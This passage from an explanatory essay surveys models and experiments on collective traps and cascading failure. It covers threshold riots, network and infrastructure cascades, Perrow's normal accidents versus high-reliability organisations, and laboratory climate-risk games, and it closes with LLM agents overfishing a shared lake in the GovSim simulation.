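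Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in people's messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The team also checked the dates when a new version replaced an old one, reasoning that a version trained on more recent human writing would strengthen the feedback loop. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates they could examine.

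Other measures gave less consistent results. When the researchers followed individual heavy users and allowed for other influences, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. They say they don't know why the drops occurred and that only randomised experiments could settle the cause. Less varied messages also don't show that users share a false belief, since people may have found a few uses for the chatbot that worked well.

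### How common such traps are

David wrote that his story "does not establish how much of the world works this way", and the same is true of every model here. The models do refute the claim that sensible people will always escape an arrangement that harms them all. They also show which facts to check in a real case, such as whether two or three people could safely agree to stop, whether people can see beyond their own neighbours, and whether a newcomer gains by joining the majority. To estimate how often such traps occur, we would have to count the groups that escaped as well as those that didn't. Escapes are easy to miss because a bad norm that dies out in its first month rarely leaves a record.

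## Models of sudden collapse

Some systems work well for years and then fail within hours, often after an event no bigger than many they had already survived. Models of sudden collapse explain this by cascades, in which a failure or behaviour spreads because each instance makes the next more likely. In the simplest models, the parts follow fixed rules and nobody directs them, so whether the whole system fails depends on how the parts differ and how they connect.

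### One person in a crowd

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The risk of arrest falls as the riot grows, so even cautious people may join a big enough riot. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each, the person with threshold 0 starts the riot by breaking a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

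If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the crowd that riots as radicals and the other as solid citizens with a demented troublemaker among them, even though the crowds differ by only one slightly more cautious person. He concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what a group does.

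The same reasoning works for any mix of thresholds. If *r*(*t*) is the share of the crowd rioting at time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If their standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 12, the riot stops at about four people, but if it is 13, almost everyone joins. Granovetter calculated that the jump occurs at about 12.2 and could find no obvious sociological explanation for it.

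By the prevention test, a single person could have limited the riot in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99. If the person with threshold 50 stays out, the riot stops at 50 people, because the next person is waiting for 51. Each of the first few people could have kept the riot trivial, but they could know this only if they knew everyone else's threshold. Other crowds contain no such person. When thresholds average 25 with a standard deviation of 20, at least ten people are always ready to join until nearly everyone is rioting, so any one of them could go home without stopping the riot.

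Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. Granovetter supposed that 1 per cent of a city's people have each threshold from 0 to 99, and that crowds of 100 form at random. About 37 per cent of these crowds contain no instigator. Another 14 per cent contain one instigator but nobody with threshold 1. So at most one person riots in just over half of the crowds, and two cities with the same mix of people can have very different histories.

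This sensitivity depends partly on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the crowd, and therefore more predictable. For example, in the crowd that stopped at one rioter, one more person joining on impulse would restart the chain.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody can see a threshold before someone acts on it. If researchers infer people's thresholds from who joined and when, the model will fit any case, whether or not an uprising occurred. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012), an essay critical of cascade models, describes them as one of the strongest lines of argument in the debate over the Arab Spring.

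### Why most shocks do nothing

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) studied what happens when each person responds only to a few neighbours, rather than to the whole crowd as in Granovetter's square. The nodes of his network can stand for people, firms or power stations. A node fails once the share of its neighbours that have failed reaches its threshold, φ, and never recovers.

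When one node fails in a large, sparse network, its neighbours usually have no other failed neighbour. A neighbour that itself has *k* neighbours will then fail only if one failure is enough, so its threshold φ must be at most 1/*k*. Watts called such nodes vulnerable. If every threshold is 0.18, a node with five neighbours is vulnerable because one failure is 0.20 of its neighbours, but a node with six is stable because one failure is only about 0.17.

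A small shock can bring down a large part of the network only if the vulnerable nodes connect to one another in a cluster that extends throughout it. The condition for this is

Σ *k*(*k* − 1) ρ*ₖ* *pₖ* > *z*

where *pₖ* is the share of nodes with *k* neighbours, ρ*ₖ* is the chance that such a node is vulnerable, and *z* is the average number of neighbours. To see where it comes from, follow a link at random. The chance that it leads to a node with *k* neighbours is *kpₖ*/*z*, since well-connected nodes have more links leading to them. That node passes the failure on with probability ρ*ₖ*, along each of its *k* − 1 other links. Adding this up over all values of *k* gives the average number of links that carry the failure onward. If it is more than one, the failure can keep spreading.

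For a random network in which every threshold is 0.18, the condition gives these results:

| Average number of neighbours | Onward links per link followed | Can a small shock spread widely? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| 2 | 1.7 | yes |
| 4 | 1.7 | yes |
| 6 | 0.9 | no |
| 8 | 0.3 | no |

Large cascades happen only in networks with an intermediate number of links. A failure cannot spread far if there are too few links, and if there are too many, most nodes have enough healthy neighbours to withstand the loss of one.

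Near the upper limit of this range, almost every shock hits stable nodes and dies out. Occasionally one spreads through the vulnerable cluster, leaving many stable nodes with several failed neighbours, and they fail too. In 1,000 trials near this limit, Watts saw one collapse of the whole network and otherwise only tiny cascades. Nothing distinguished the shock that caused the collapse from the harmless ones in advance. A long record of surviving shocks is therefore weak evidence that such a network is safe. Near the lower limit, cascades come in all sizes, so medium-sized failures might give some warning.

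A network becomes more fragile when its nodes' thresholds vary more, because some nodes are then both well connected and easy to topple. More variation in the number of neighbours makes it sturdier against random shocks, although a shock to one of the best-connected nodes is then especially dangerous. Watts did not have enough data on the sizes of real cascades to tell which real systems are near either limit.

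### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this kind of mutual dependence. Each node in network A is paired with one node in network B, and a node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the main connected body of its own network.

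The cascade starts when a random share of the nodes in network A fail, along with their partners in network B. These losses cut off some of A's surviving nodes from its main body, so they fail too and take their partners in B with them. That cuts off more nodes in B, which disables their partners in A, and the damage goes back and forth until no more nodes fail or none are left.

If nodes have *a* links on average, a single random network keeps a main connected cluster as long as more than 1/*a* of its nodes survive the initial damage. Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that the threshold for two interdependent networks is 2.4554/*a*. With an average of four links, the single network can lose up to 75 per cent of its nodes, but the pair collapses after losing about 39 per cent.

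The pair also collapses differently. As damage to a single network approaches the critical level, its main body shrinks smoothly to nothing. In the pair, 31.4 per cent of nodes are still working just above the critical level and essentially none just below it. Two equations explain the difference. Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage and *S* the share still working at the end. The chance that a node has at least one link to the working body is 1 − *e*^(−*aS*), so for a single network

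*S* = *p*(1 − *e*^(−*aS*)).

In the pair, a node needs such a link in its own network and its partner needs one in the other, so the chance is squared:

*S* = *p*(1 − *e*^(−*aS*))².

Suppose only 1 per cent of nodes are working and each node has four links on average in each network. A node then has about a 4 per cent chance of a link to the working body in one network, but only about a 0.15 per cent chance of such links in both. A single network can sustain a working body that small, but the pair must keep a large one or lose it altogether.

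The collapse can look as if it is stopping. The following sequence, calculated with the method of Buldyrev and colleagues, shows what happens when 60 per cent of nodes survive the initial damage, just under the critical 61.4 per cent. Each stage is another round of failures in one of the networks.

| Stage | Share of nodes still working |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 8 | 30% |
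| 11 | 25% |
| 13 | 18% |
| 14 | 11% |
| 15 | 0% |

Between stages 4 and 11, the pair loses at most about two percentage points per stage, so an observer might think the worst is over. This slow period lasts longer when the initial damage is closer to the critical level.

Hubs, the nodes with very many links, help hold a single network together when nodes fail at random. But when two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other that is easily cut off. Paired networks with a few large hubs and many small nodes are therefore more fragile than evenly connected pairs.

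### Real grids and banks

In a real grid, some nodes may be able to work without a partner. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a follow-up to Buldyrev's model, also covers networks of this kind. Their collapse can still be abrupt, and it becomes gradual only when few enough nodes need a partner. Self-sufficient nodes also help the pair of networks survive more damage. Suppose half the power stations could run without their computers, and half the computers had their own generators. If nodes had four links on average within their own network, each self-sufficient node would have about two links to others like it. These nodes could keep a connected group working until random damage had removed half of them, even if all the other nodes failed.

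When a power line fails, its current shifts at once to other lines and can overload one far away, so failures don't have to spread from neighbour to neighbour. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared measures based only on a grid's connections with the blackout sizes in a model of cascading power failure. Some trends were similar, but for individual simulations the measures were only mildly correlated with blackout size. Hines and his colleagues concluded that judging a grid's vulnerability by its connections alone can be misleading.

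Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, found that simple models can either understate or overstate a power grid's vulnerability. The grid was much more vulnerable in a model of how power failures actually spread than in a simple contagion model. But in all but the most extreme case, linking the grid more closely to its communication network made the grid less vulnerable, the opposite of what simple interdependent models predict. This makes sense if communication mainly helps operators respond, and a power station that loses its signal can keep running. In Buldyrev's model, losing the signal always shuts the station down.

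The simple models also leave out anyone who might intervene. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) presents a control policy for a coupled grid. The policy first identifies the unavoidable failures, where the damage has physically cut nodes off. It then redistributes power so that the remaining communication nodes have enough to work and no line overloads. In many of the paper's scenarios, the results were close to the best possible. An operator who can carry out such a policy is in control by the prevention test, even if the cascade began without an operator. But the operator can do so only if enough of the communication network survives and there is enough time to act.

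Watts also assumed that all of a node's neighbours have equal weight, but a bank may have lent far more to one borrower than to another. Suppose a bank fails if it loses a quarter of its loans. If it has ten equal borrowers, it can survive a single default, but not if the borrower who defaults owes half the total. Prompted by work on risk in financial networks, Hurd and Gleeson (2012), in *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights*, extended the model to links of random weight and found a way to calculate how far a cascade spreads. Banks can also respond to losses by selling assets, calling in loans or borrowing from a central bank. Some of these responses stop a cascade and others speed it up, so a fixed threshold is a poor description of a bank in a crisis.

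### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a similar conclusion about industrial disasters without using equations. His theory grew out of a paper he wrote on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow (2012) explained in *Getting to Catastrophe* that in a normal accident, everyone tries very hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact in a way nobody expected and start a cascade.

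Perrow thought that such accidents were inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes interactive complexity as the potential for parts to interact in unplanned ways that people can't see or can't immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects many others. A university is complex, but there is usually time to sort out unexpected problems. In a plant that is both complex and tightly coupled, the damage may spread before the operators understand what is happening.

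Such a plant is also difficult to manage. It needs central control and strict procedures because tight coupling leaves no time to discuss what to do, but it also needs people on the spot to use their own judgement because it is too complex for procedures to cover every combination of faults. Adding safety devices gives the system more parts that can interact. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

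Perrow proposed building systems from separate modules so that a failure in one would not spread to the rest. Where that was impossible and an accident could be catastrophic, he thought society should do without the system. He wrote in a 2011 article, *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, that some systems are "just too dangerous to exist".

A year later he no longer counted Fukushima as a normal accident. The plant's owner had admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, so it had not tried hard to be safe. He said the same of Chernobyl. He thought tight coupling had allowed failures to cascade in the 2008 financial crisis, but also that people had ignored years of warnings and that fraud had become easy. Fewer people are therefore blameless under his theory than its name suggests. No operator could have prevented the cascade in a true normal accident, but by the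 definition used here, someone with the power to refuse permission for the plant could have.

### Organisations that rarely fail

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) set out to explain why some hazardous organisations seemed to avoid the failures that Perrow expected. They studied an electricity company, air traffic control and, most closely, flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. The carrier crews were young and mostly inexperienced, and almost all of them were replaced every 40 months.

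In April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* made its 250,000th arrested landing, in which a cable across the deck stops the aircraft. For each landing the crew must set four arresting engines for the aircraft's weight, which makes about a million settings in all. The ship had no record of a reportable setting error that had led to the loss of an aircraft. As the crew called out the settings, up to a dozen people around the ship might be listening for mistakes. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations if something looked dangerous, and faced no punishment for being wrong. Rochlin and colleagues credited the ship's record to such overlap, constant training, and negotiation between units.

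These practices may work only because the systems are less tightly coupled than they look. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart. It is almost always safe for the sailor to call off a landing because the airspace around a carrier is usually fairly empty, whereas a pilot who does the same at a busy airport may fly into the path of another aircraft. If the systems in the high-reliability studies were loosely coupled, their good records support Perrow's theory.

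Those studies also covered only part of each organisation, as *Organizing for Reliability* points out. Flight operations are only one of a carrier's tasks. The *Enterprise* had an excellent landing record but ran aground off San Diego, perhaps partly because of an unusually demanding exercise.

Perrow's classification also has problems. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but commercial aircraft rarely crash, and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in more than 60 years. He ranked mining lower, though it has always been dangerous. Leveson and colleagues attribute these mismatches partly to his treating all plants in an industry as if they had the same design. They also quote his admission that he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled systems were from a rough idea of how often they failed, which would make the link between those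 properties and accidents partly circular.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

The arguments on both sides have changed little over the years, as Haavik (2021) observed in *Debates and politics in safety science*. One reason is that almost any record seems to fit both theories. A near miss can be read as evidence of luck or of effective defences. Silvast and Kelman (2013) argue in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that no evidence could refute Perrow's view. However long a system has run safely, it could still have a normal accident, and whether a past accident counts as normal depends on where one draws the system's boundaries.

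A claim about accident rates would be easier to test. Researchers would have to measure each plant's complexity and coupling from its design, before looking at its accidents, and then compare plants with similar hazards over the same period. Perrow's theory predicts that complex, tightly coupled plants will have more accidents even if they follow the best practices. The high-reliability view predicts that among those plants, the ones with good practices will have far fewer accidents than the others, perhaps as few as simpler plants. The sample must include organisations with bad records, since they may have had the same practices as the successful ones, in which case the practices wouldn't explain the difference.

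For the worst disasters, such a comparison would need a very large sample. A plant with a 1 in 300 chance of catastrophe each year has a 90 per cent chance of running for 30 years without one, and a plant with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.7 per cent chance. Thirty years without a catastrophe are therefore weak evidence of which risk a plant carries. Researchers can study smaller accidents instead, but the causes of small leaks may differ from the causes of catastrophes.

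In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied 70 US oil refineries between 1993 and 1997. He found a statistically significant relationship between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases of hazardous substances. He suggested that tight coupling can result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. The word "validated" is too strong, because high-reliability researchers would also expect money for staff, training and backup equipment to reduce accidents. But the result does answer a common criticism of Perrow, reported by Le Coze (2015) in *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, that he gave technology itself too large a role in causing accidents. If budget cuts can make a plant tightly coupled, its managers have some control over how often accidents happen, even when no operator can stop one that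 has begun.

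## Laboratory experiments with people

Models show what would happen if people behaved in a certain way, while laboratory experiments put real people in similar situations and pay them according to the outcome. Because the experimenters write the rules, they know from the start how much any one participant can affect the outcome, whereas investigators of a real disaster have to work that out afterwards.

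### Six players and one target

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave groups of six players €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into the group's common fund, and players kept whatever they had not paid in. If the fund held less than €120 at the end, the players risked losing all the money they had kept. The risk was 90 per cent for some groups, 50 per cent for others and 10 per cent for the rest.

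If everyone pays €2 a round, the group reaches the target and each player keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. At the lowest risk, players do better if nobody pays, so a group that misses the target has not made a mistake. At the highest risk, the game resembles the stag hunt, because each player does best by matching the other five, whether they each pay €20 or nothing.

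Even at 90 per cent, only about half the groups reached the target. By the prevention test, no player controlled the outcome at the start, because one player's €40 is only a third of the target. This can change late in the game, because if the fund stands at €116 before the last round, any player with €4 left can supply the rest alone.

Some players do rescue their groups. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and the Oxford researcher Stefania Innocenti ran the 90 per cent version with 540 students, using pounds. About 35 per cent of the players paid less than their fair share of £20, and groups succeeded when the other members paid enough extra to cover the shortfall. In one group with four low payers, one of the other two paid £40, the whole endowment, and the other paid £28. The rest of a group usually couldn't make up a shortfall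 that large.

Early losses did not make the low payers more generous. Some groups faced four deadlines before the final one, and missing them cost every member £1, £4, £8 and £16 respectively. Of these 30 groups, 18 missed at least one early deadline, and the 30 groups reached the final target about as often as groups without early deadlines. The paper calls the low payers "extortioners", which is stronger than the evidence supports. The label covers anyone who paid under £20, including a player who paid £18 and thought the others would pay enough to reach the target.

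The failure rate among students is a poor guide to how often other people would fail at the same game. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues ran the game at 90 per cent risk with 324 visitors to a fair in Barcelona, aged 11 to 73. Every group reached the target, including those with the same endowments and choices as in the original experiment. The visitors paid more than necessary in the early rounds and stopped once the target was safe. In groups with unequal endowments, players who started with €20 gave about 71 per cent of their money, and those who started with €60 gave about 47 per cent.

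### An unknown threshold

Players in the €40 game know exactly how much they have to pay, whereas fishing fleets often don't know how small a stock can get before it collapses. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how uncertainty about such a threshold affects cooperation, using 400 students in groups of ten.

Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, regardless of who bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a total for the group and pledged their own amounts, but neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding.

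If everyone buys 15 chips, each spends €6. A player who instead buys nothing saves the €6 but makes everyone, including herself, lose €15, so she has no reason to cheat. In other versions of the game, the size of the loss was uncertain (between €10 and €20), the threshold was uncertain (equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips), or both were.

| Version | Average proposal for the group | Ten times the average pledge | Chips bought, on average |
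|---|---|---|---|
| Everything known | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| Loss uncertain | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| Threshold uncertain | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 155 | 80 |

Eighteen of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss. Among the 20 groups that didn't know it, 16 were certain to suffer the loss and the other four had at most a 20 per cent chance of avoiding it. The larger proposals and pledges in these groups were mostly attempts to get other people to pay. The group would have done best to buy 200 chips, but some players proposed fewer because they thought a lower number would be more credible.

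The two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold each had one player who bought far fewer chips than promised. The others had bought enough that this player could have prevented the loss, and so was in control by the prevention test. But a typical group with an uncertain threshold bought about 77 chips, and no one could buy more than 20, so no single player could have raised the total to even the lowest possible threshold.

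In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), the same researchers calculated how much uncertainty such a group can withstand. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *R* chips wide. Once the group's total is inside that range, each further chip reduces everyone's chance of losing €15 by 1/*R*. Including the five cents that every chip pays, the chip is worth

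15/*R* + 0.05 euros

to the player who buys it. The expensive chips cost €1, so buying one pays only if *R* is less than about 15.8. With a wider range, a chip can still be worth far more than €1 to the ten players together, but the buyer gets only a tenth of that benefit, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

| Possible thresholds | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
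|---|---|---|---|
| 150 only | €15.05 for the 150th chip | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | none | 18% |

Behaviour changed where the calculation predicted it would. A small change in what the players knew was enough to turn a problem they could usually solve into one they almost never solved. The six other groups in the second row still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss, while every group in the third and fourth rows was certain to suffer it. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they are not separate confirmation. All the players came from the same student population, so differences in character are unlikely to explain the pattern.

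But the dividing line depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were €95 instead of €15, the line would fall at a range of 100 chips by the same formula, and buying 200 chips would be an equilibrium even in the most uncertain version. Experimenters can't take €95 from students who start with €31. Real catastrophes may do much more damage relative to the cost of preventing them, so people might cooperate under more uncertainty than these students did.

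In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether a warning partway through would help. They gave 240 people $40 each to play a ten-round game in groups of six. Groups that knew the target was $120 had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. When the target could be anything from $0 to $240, the chance was 42 per cent. Some of the uncertain groups received a message in round six that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84–156 did not help (38 per cent). When the message narrowed it to $108–132, the chance was 61 per cent, but with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement over 42 per cent was not statistically significant.

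The 42 per cent looks much better than the near-certain failure in Barrett and Dannenberg's groups, partly because the range started at zero, so every dollar reduced the risk, whereas their first 100 chips did nothing to prevent the loss. More surprisingly, after the precise warning only two of the ten groups paid enough to be completely safe, which would have taken $22 each. Most aimed for about $20 each, which left roughly an even chance of disaster.

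### Punishing the honest taster

The emperor's dilemma model assumed that people who obey a norm only under pressure will also enforce it, to look sincere. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) later tested this assumption. Willer and Macy were also two of the model's three authors. The paper began with a wine tasting for 52 students, each of whom believed that five other people were taking part by computer, though these other tasters were simulated.

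Each student tasted three wines. A and B came from the same bottle, and C was the same wine with vinegar added. Four simulated tasters went first, giving A high marks and rating B lower than C on average. The student went next, followed by a sixth taster who disagreed with the others and rated A and B equally. Of the 51 students whose data survived a computer crash, 27 rated B below A.

Half of the students then graded each taster's skill publicly, and the other half graded anonymously. Students who had gone along with the group graded its members above the dissenter in public, but graded the dissenter higher when they were anonymous. Students who had not gone along graded the dissenter higher in both cases.

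Some of the 27 may have liked A better, since 11 other students preferred B to an identical wine. But people who sincerely preferred A would have had no reason to favour the dissenter when nobody was watching. A more serious weakness is that the comparison divides only 27 people between two conditions, too few to say how strong the effect is. Conformity also has limits. In a pilot with 18 students, the simulated tasters praised the wine with vinegar, and the students ignored them.

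The second study used a passage of nonsense that Alan Sokal had written to expose academic journals that would publish unintelligible work. The researchers attributed it to an invented Harvard professor. Sixteen students who graded it privately gave it an average of 1.56, where an A counts as 4. Another 60, who graded it publicly after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it an average of 2.73. Students who gave it high marks then graded its admirers above its lone critic in public but about equally in private, whereas the wine tasters had privately preferred the critic in their experiment.

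People would have less reason to scold dissenters if everyone could tell when the scolding was insincere. In the third study, 45 students read about someone who had publicly praised the same nonsense text. In one version, this person rated a fellow admirer's competence at 8 out of 10 and a critic's at 3; in the other, both got 5. The students guessed that the person's private opinion of the text was 7.7 out of 10, on average, when the person had rated the critic lower, and 6.3 when the ratings were equal. Criticising a dissenter made the praise look more sincere, so a group in which many people criticise dissenters will appear to support its norm more than it does.

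These results support separate steps in the model, but no group in the studies trapped itself. The researchers scripted the consensus, and the students lost nothing by criticising the dissenter. Willer and colleagues expect stronger effects in groups whose members depend on each other's approval. That may be right, but members of such groups may also know each other's real opinions better, as in the vegetarian housing co-operatives that were evidence against the original model.

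### Swings in a supply chain

A group can also do badly when its members all want the same thing. In the beer distribution game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and try to keep their combined costs down. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place their own with the next firm up the chain, but orders and deliveries take time to arrive. Sterman (1987) used the game in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* to study how such decisions, each made with limited information, affect how a whole system behaves.

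The problem can arise even in a single shop. Suppose a shopkeeper sells 4 cases a week, likes to have 12 in stock, and receives each order three weeks after placing it. Sales then rise to 8 cases a week and stay there. Every week she orders as many cases as she has just sold, plus the number by which her stock falls below 12. This rule ignores the cases already on their way, though it seems sensible.

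| Week after the rise | Sold | Stock at the end of the week | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | 32 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 32 | 0 |

She orders nothing in week 9 either. By week 12 her stock is back to zero and she is ordering 20 cases again, although her customers have bought 8 a week throughout. If she had counted the cases on their way, she could have ordered 20 cases once and 8 a week after that. Her stock would have returned to 12 in week 4 and stayed there.

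Her supplier sees orders climb to 20 and then stop. If he follows the same rule, his orders will swing even more, and so on up the chain. In the standard version of the game, customer demand changes only once, from four cases a week to eight. Players' costs are typically about ten times what they would have been with good ordering, and many players assume that customers' orders were erratic. One careful player can avoid adding to the swings but can't stop the other three from overreacting.

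Knowing more about customer demand doesn't eliminate the swings in orders. In an experiment reported in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006), every player knew the range of possible demand and how likely each level was. The researchers had also removed the usual operational causes of swings, but the swings still appeared. However, Fu and Gonzalez, at Carnegie Mellon University, found that players improved significantly when they repeated the game. Nobody gains by over-ordering, so a player who understands the delays has good reason to use that knowledge.

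### Talking and fining

Hardin thought that people sharing a commons needed coercion. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether people could manage a commons without an outside authority. Players in their games could talk to each other, fine each other, or do both. Talking alone improved results. When players could fine each other but not talk, they fined so heavily that the costs cancelled out the benefits. Groups did best when they could talk first and then choose their own system of fines.

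Even very limited communication can help. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020) ran a ten-round game like Milinski's with 351 students in Kunming, China, at a 50 per cent risk of loss. Between rounds, some groups could answer up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether they expected to reach the target.

| Group size | Success without questions | Success with questions |
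|---|---|---|
| 3 | just over 50% | over 90% |
| 7 | over 30% | 60% |
| 11 | around 10% | around 20% |

Each figure comes from only 8 to 11 groups, but the researchers got similar results when they repeated the experiment in northern China and with people from 33 countries. The questions kept the more cooperative players from giving up when the group fell behind, but didn't change the free riders. The table gives reason to doubt that talking will be enough in large systems, since groups of 11 that could communicate did worse than groups of three that couldn't.

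Communication can also help groups leave a bad pattern. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Tavoni and others in which software made the poorer players pay the maximum for three rounds while the richer ones paid nothing. The richer players continued to pay much less once everyone could choose how much to pay. Groups were much more likely to reach the target if they could exchange non-binding pledges, because the richer players could signal that they would make up the difference and the poorer ones were willing to believe them.

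Ostrom thought large problems might be easier to solve through many smaller groups, each with its own reasons to act, which she called a polycentric approach. Milinski and Marotzke (2022), in *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, tested the idea with 396 students in groups of nine. Each group had to raise €180 or face a 90 per cent risk of losing its savings. Some groups played as a single unit. Others were split into three teams of three, and each team member earned a bonus of up to €8 if the team approached or reached €60. The groups with bonuses raised significantly more money and were about 30 per cent more successful at reaching the target.

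This comparison changes two things at once, because the groups with bonuses had both small teams and extra money. The experimenters paid the bonuses, which could add up to €72 for a group that needed to raise €180. Milinski and Marotzke intended them to represent savings on energy bills, which do reward some kinds of climate action. The result supports small teams when their members benefit directly from what they do, but it doesn't show that dividing people into small teams helps by itself.

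In another version, teams could vote to fine one another. They did so an average of nine times per game, but contributions were no higher than in similar groups without fines. Each fine applied to every member of a team, including those who had paid their share. Those members then paid less in later rounds, which cancelled out the extra money from the free riders. Fines are more likely to work if they fall only on the people who broke the rules.

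### Beyond the laboratory

Most of these games last about an hour, and the players usually know which round is the last. This should make cooperation harder than in a village where neighbours expect to deal with each other for decades. But the laboratory also makes cooperation easier, because players lose their own money the same day if the group fails. Much of the harm from climate change, by contrast, will fall on people who are too young to pay for preventing it or not yet born.

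The fixed rules are a larger difference. People outside the laboratory can sometimes expel a free rider, appoint a manager or make a binding promise, but players in Milinski's game can't. Ostrom's *Reformulating the Commons* is about common-pool resources, such as fisheries, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is gone for everyone else. An early version of the paper on fines, *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, points out that fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly made their own rules, watched each other and punished those who broke them.

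According to Milinski and Marotzke's summary of Ostrom's field research, these arrangements rely on trust and modest penalties, and are much easier to create for a local resource than for a global one. Other shared resources have continued to deteriorate, but the successes show that an experiment with fixed rules can exclude the participants' most useful option, which is to change the rules.

Countries have occasionally changed the rules of a global problem too. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It restricted trade with countries that did not take part, which turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If a country would lose more from the trade restrictions than it would save by staying out, it will want to join as long as it expects others to.

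## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers have begun to run games like these with AI agents instead of people. Each agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which reads a description of its situation and replies with what it will do. A researcher can repeat the same situation many times with a group and change one sentence of the instructions. The group can also consist entirely of copies of one model, which is impossible with people.

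### Overfishing a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model fish the same lake for up to 12 months. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then learn what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish never recover. A full lake can therefore supply 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a sheep pasture and a polluted river.

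Most of the 15 models did not last the full 12 months in any run. The best, GPT-4o, lasted that long in 53 per cent of its runs. Many groups emptied the lake in the first month, before they could talk, with each agent taking 20 tons on average. No single agent could have saved such a group for long. If one agent had caught nothing, the remaining 20 tons of fish would have grown to 40, and the other four could have caught them all a month later.

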